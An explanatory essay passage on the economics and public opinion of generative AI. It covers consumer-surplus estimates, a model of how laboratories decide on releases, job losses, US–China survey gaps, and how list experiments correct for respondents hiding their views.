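Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated this value for Americans in the Wall Street Journal in 2025. They asked users of generative AI how much someone would have to pay them to give it up for a month. The average was $98. With about 82 million adult users, that comes to:

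$98 × 12 months × 82 million = about $96 billion a year

Their published figure for 2024 was $97 billion, compared with about $7 billion in American revenue from generative AI for the leading companies.

The estimate probably overstates what users would pay, because people usually demand more to give something up than they would spend to get it. A few enthusiasts can also raise the average, and many users could switch to another tool if they lost only one. People may also value a product highly without being better off for using it. Chen, for example, wanted to buy back a companion that she found addictive.

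Users can get more value from a product than the company earns in profit, because competition pushes prices down towards costs and a company cannot charge each person the most they would pay. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured only about 2% of the total value of their innovations.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, expresses a similar idea in a model of how laboratories release AI. A private laboratory chooses the release policy that maximises

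π − χJ

where π is its profit, J is the total harm and χ is the share of the harm that it takes into account. Society as a whole also counts benefits such as privacy, competition and local control, which bring the laboratory no profit unless users pay for them. A company may therefore keep a model closed even when opening it would benefit the public more. But if χ is less than 1, the laboratory also ignores some of the harm, so it may release a dangerous model too freely.

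### Why a useful tool does not replace a wage

A worker who loses a job cannot pay rent with the consumer surplus from a chatbot. Zhou, in Hangzhou, lost a job that paid $3,640 a month. Even at the American average of $98 a month, the surplus would equal less than 3% of that salary. A worker in this position probably had the same chatbot before the dismissal, so it does not compensate for the loss at all.

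The gains and losses also fall on different people. Another ChinaFile contributor argues that productivity gains go first to capital and technology, while labour bears most of the burden of adjustment. Free tools are a partial exception because their users benefit immediately, but the tools do not compensate the people whose work they replace.

### Do people expect to benefit?

In surveys, people in China express much more optimism about AI than people in the United States. In a 2024 online survey, the polling company Ipsos asked 23,685 adults in 32 countries whether they agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". In China 83% agreed, compared with 39% in the United States.

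The public relations firm Edelman found a similar gap in late 2025, when it surveyed about 1,000 people in each of five countries. It reported that 87% of Chinese respondents trusted AI, compared with 32% of Americans. In China 54% embraced the growing use of AI and 10% rejected it, while in the United States 17% embraced it and 49% rejected it.

None of these questions covers whether respondents expect to gain personally. Someone could agree that AI products do more good than harm and still fear losing a job to them. A better survey would have separate questions about the respondent's income, job, living costs and access to services.

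The Chinese results may also be too high because online panels tend to include too many urban, educated and well-paid people, who are more likely to use AI and profit from it. This bias cannot explain the whole gap. Even if the Ipsos respondents represented only half of China's adults and nobody in the other half agreed with the statement, the national figure would be 0.5 × 83% = 41.5%, slightly above the American one.

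### What list experiments can correct

Chinese respondents may also hide doubts about AI, because the government strongly promotes it and criticising it could feel like criticising official policy. Researchers can reduce this problem with a list experiment, in which people say how many statements they agree with but not which ones.

A researcher might randomly divide 2,000 people into two equal groups. The control group sees four harmless statements, and the other group sees the same four plus "AI will do people like me more good than harm". If the control group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the other group with 2.7, about 60% agree with the added statement. The researcher could compare that figure with the answers of a third group asked directly.

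Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used this method in 2020 to study support for the Communist Party. More than 90% of respondents expressed support when asked directly, but the list experiments put support between 50% and 70%. Opinions about AI products are less sensitive than opinions about the Party, so fewer people probably hide them. Concealment alone could explain the gap in the Ipsos survey only if more than half of the Chinese respondents who agreed were insincere.

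List experiments are less precise than direct questions. If the number of statements people agree with has a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error in the example is about 9 percentage points, compared with about 3 for a direct question put to 1,000 people. List experiments also don't make an urban online sample representative. For that, researchers need to interview people offline and in rural areas. They can't correct for censorship either, because people who have heard little about AI's harms may sincerely expect to benefit.
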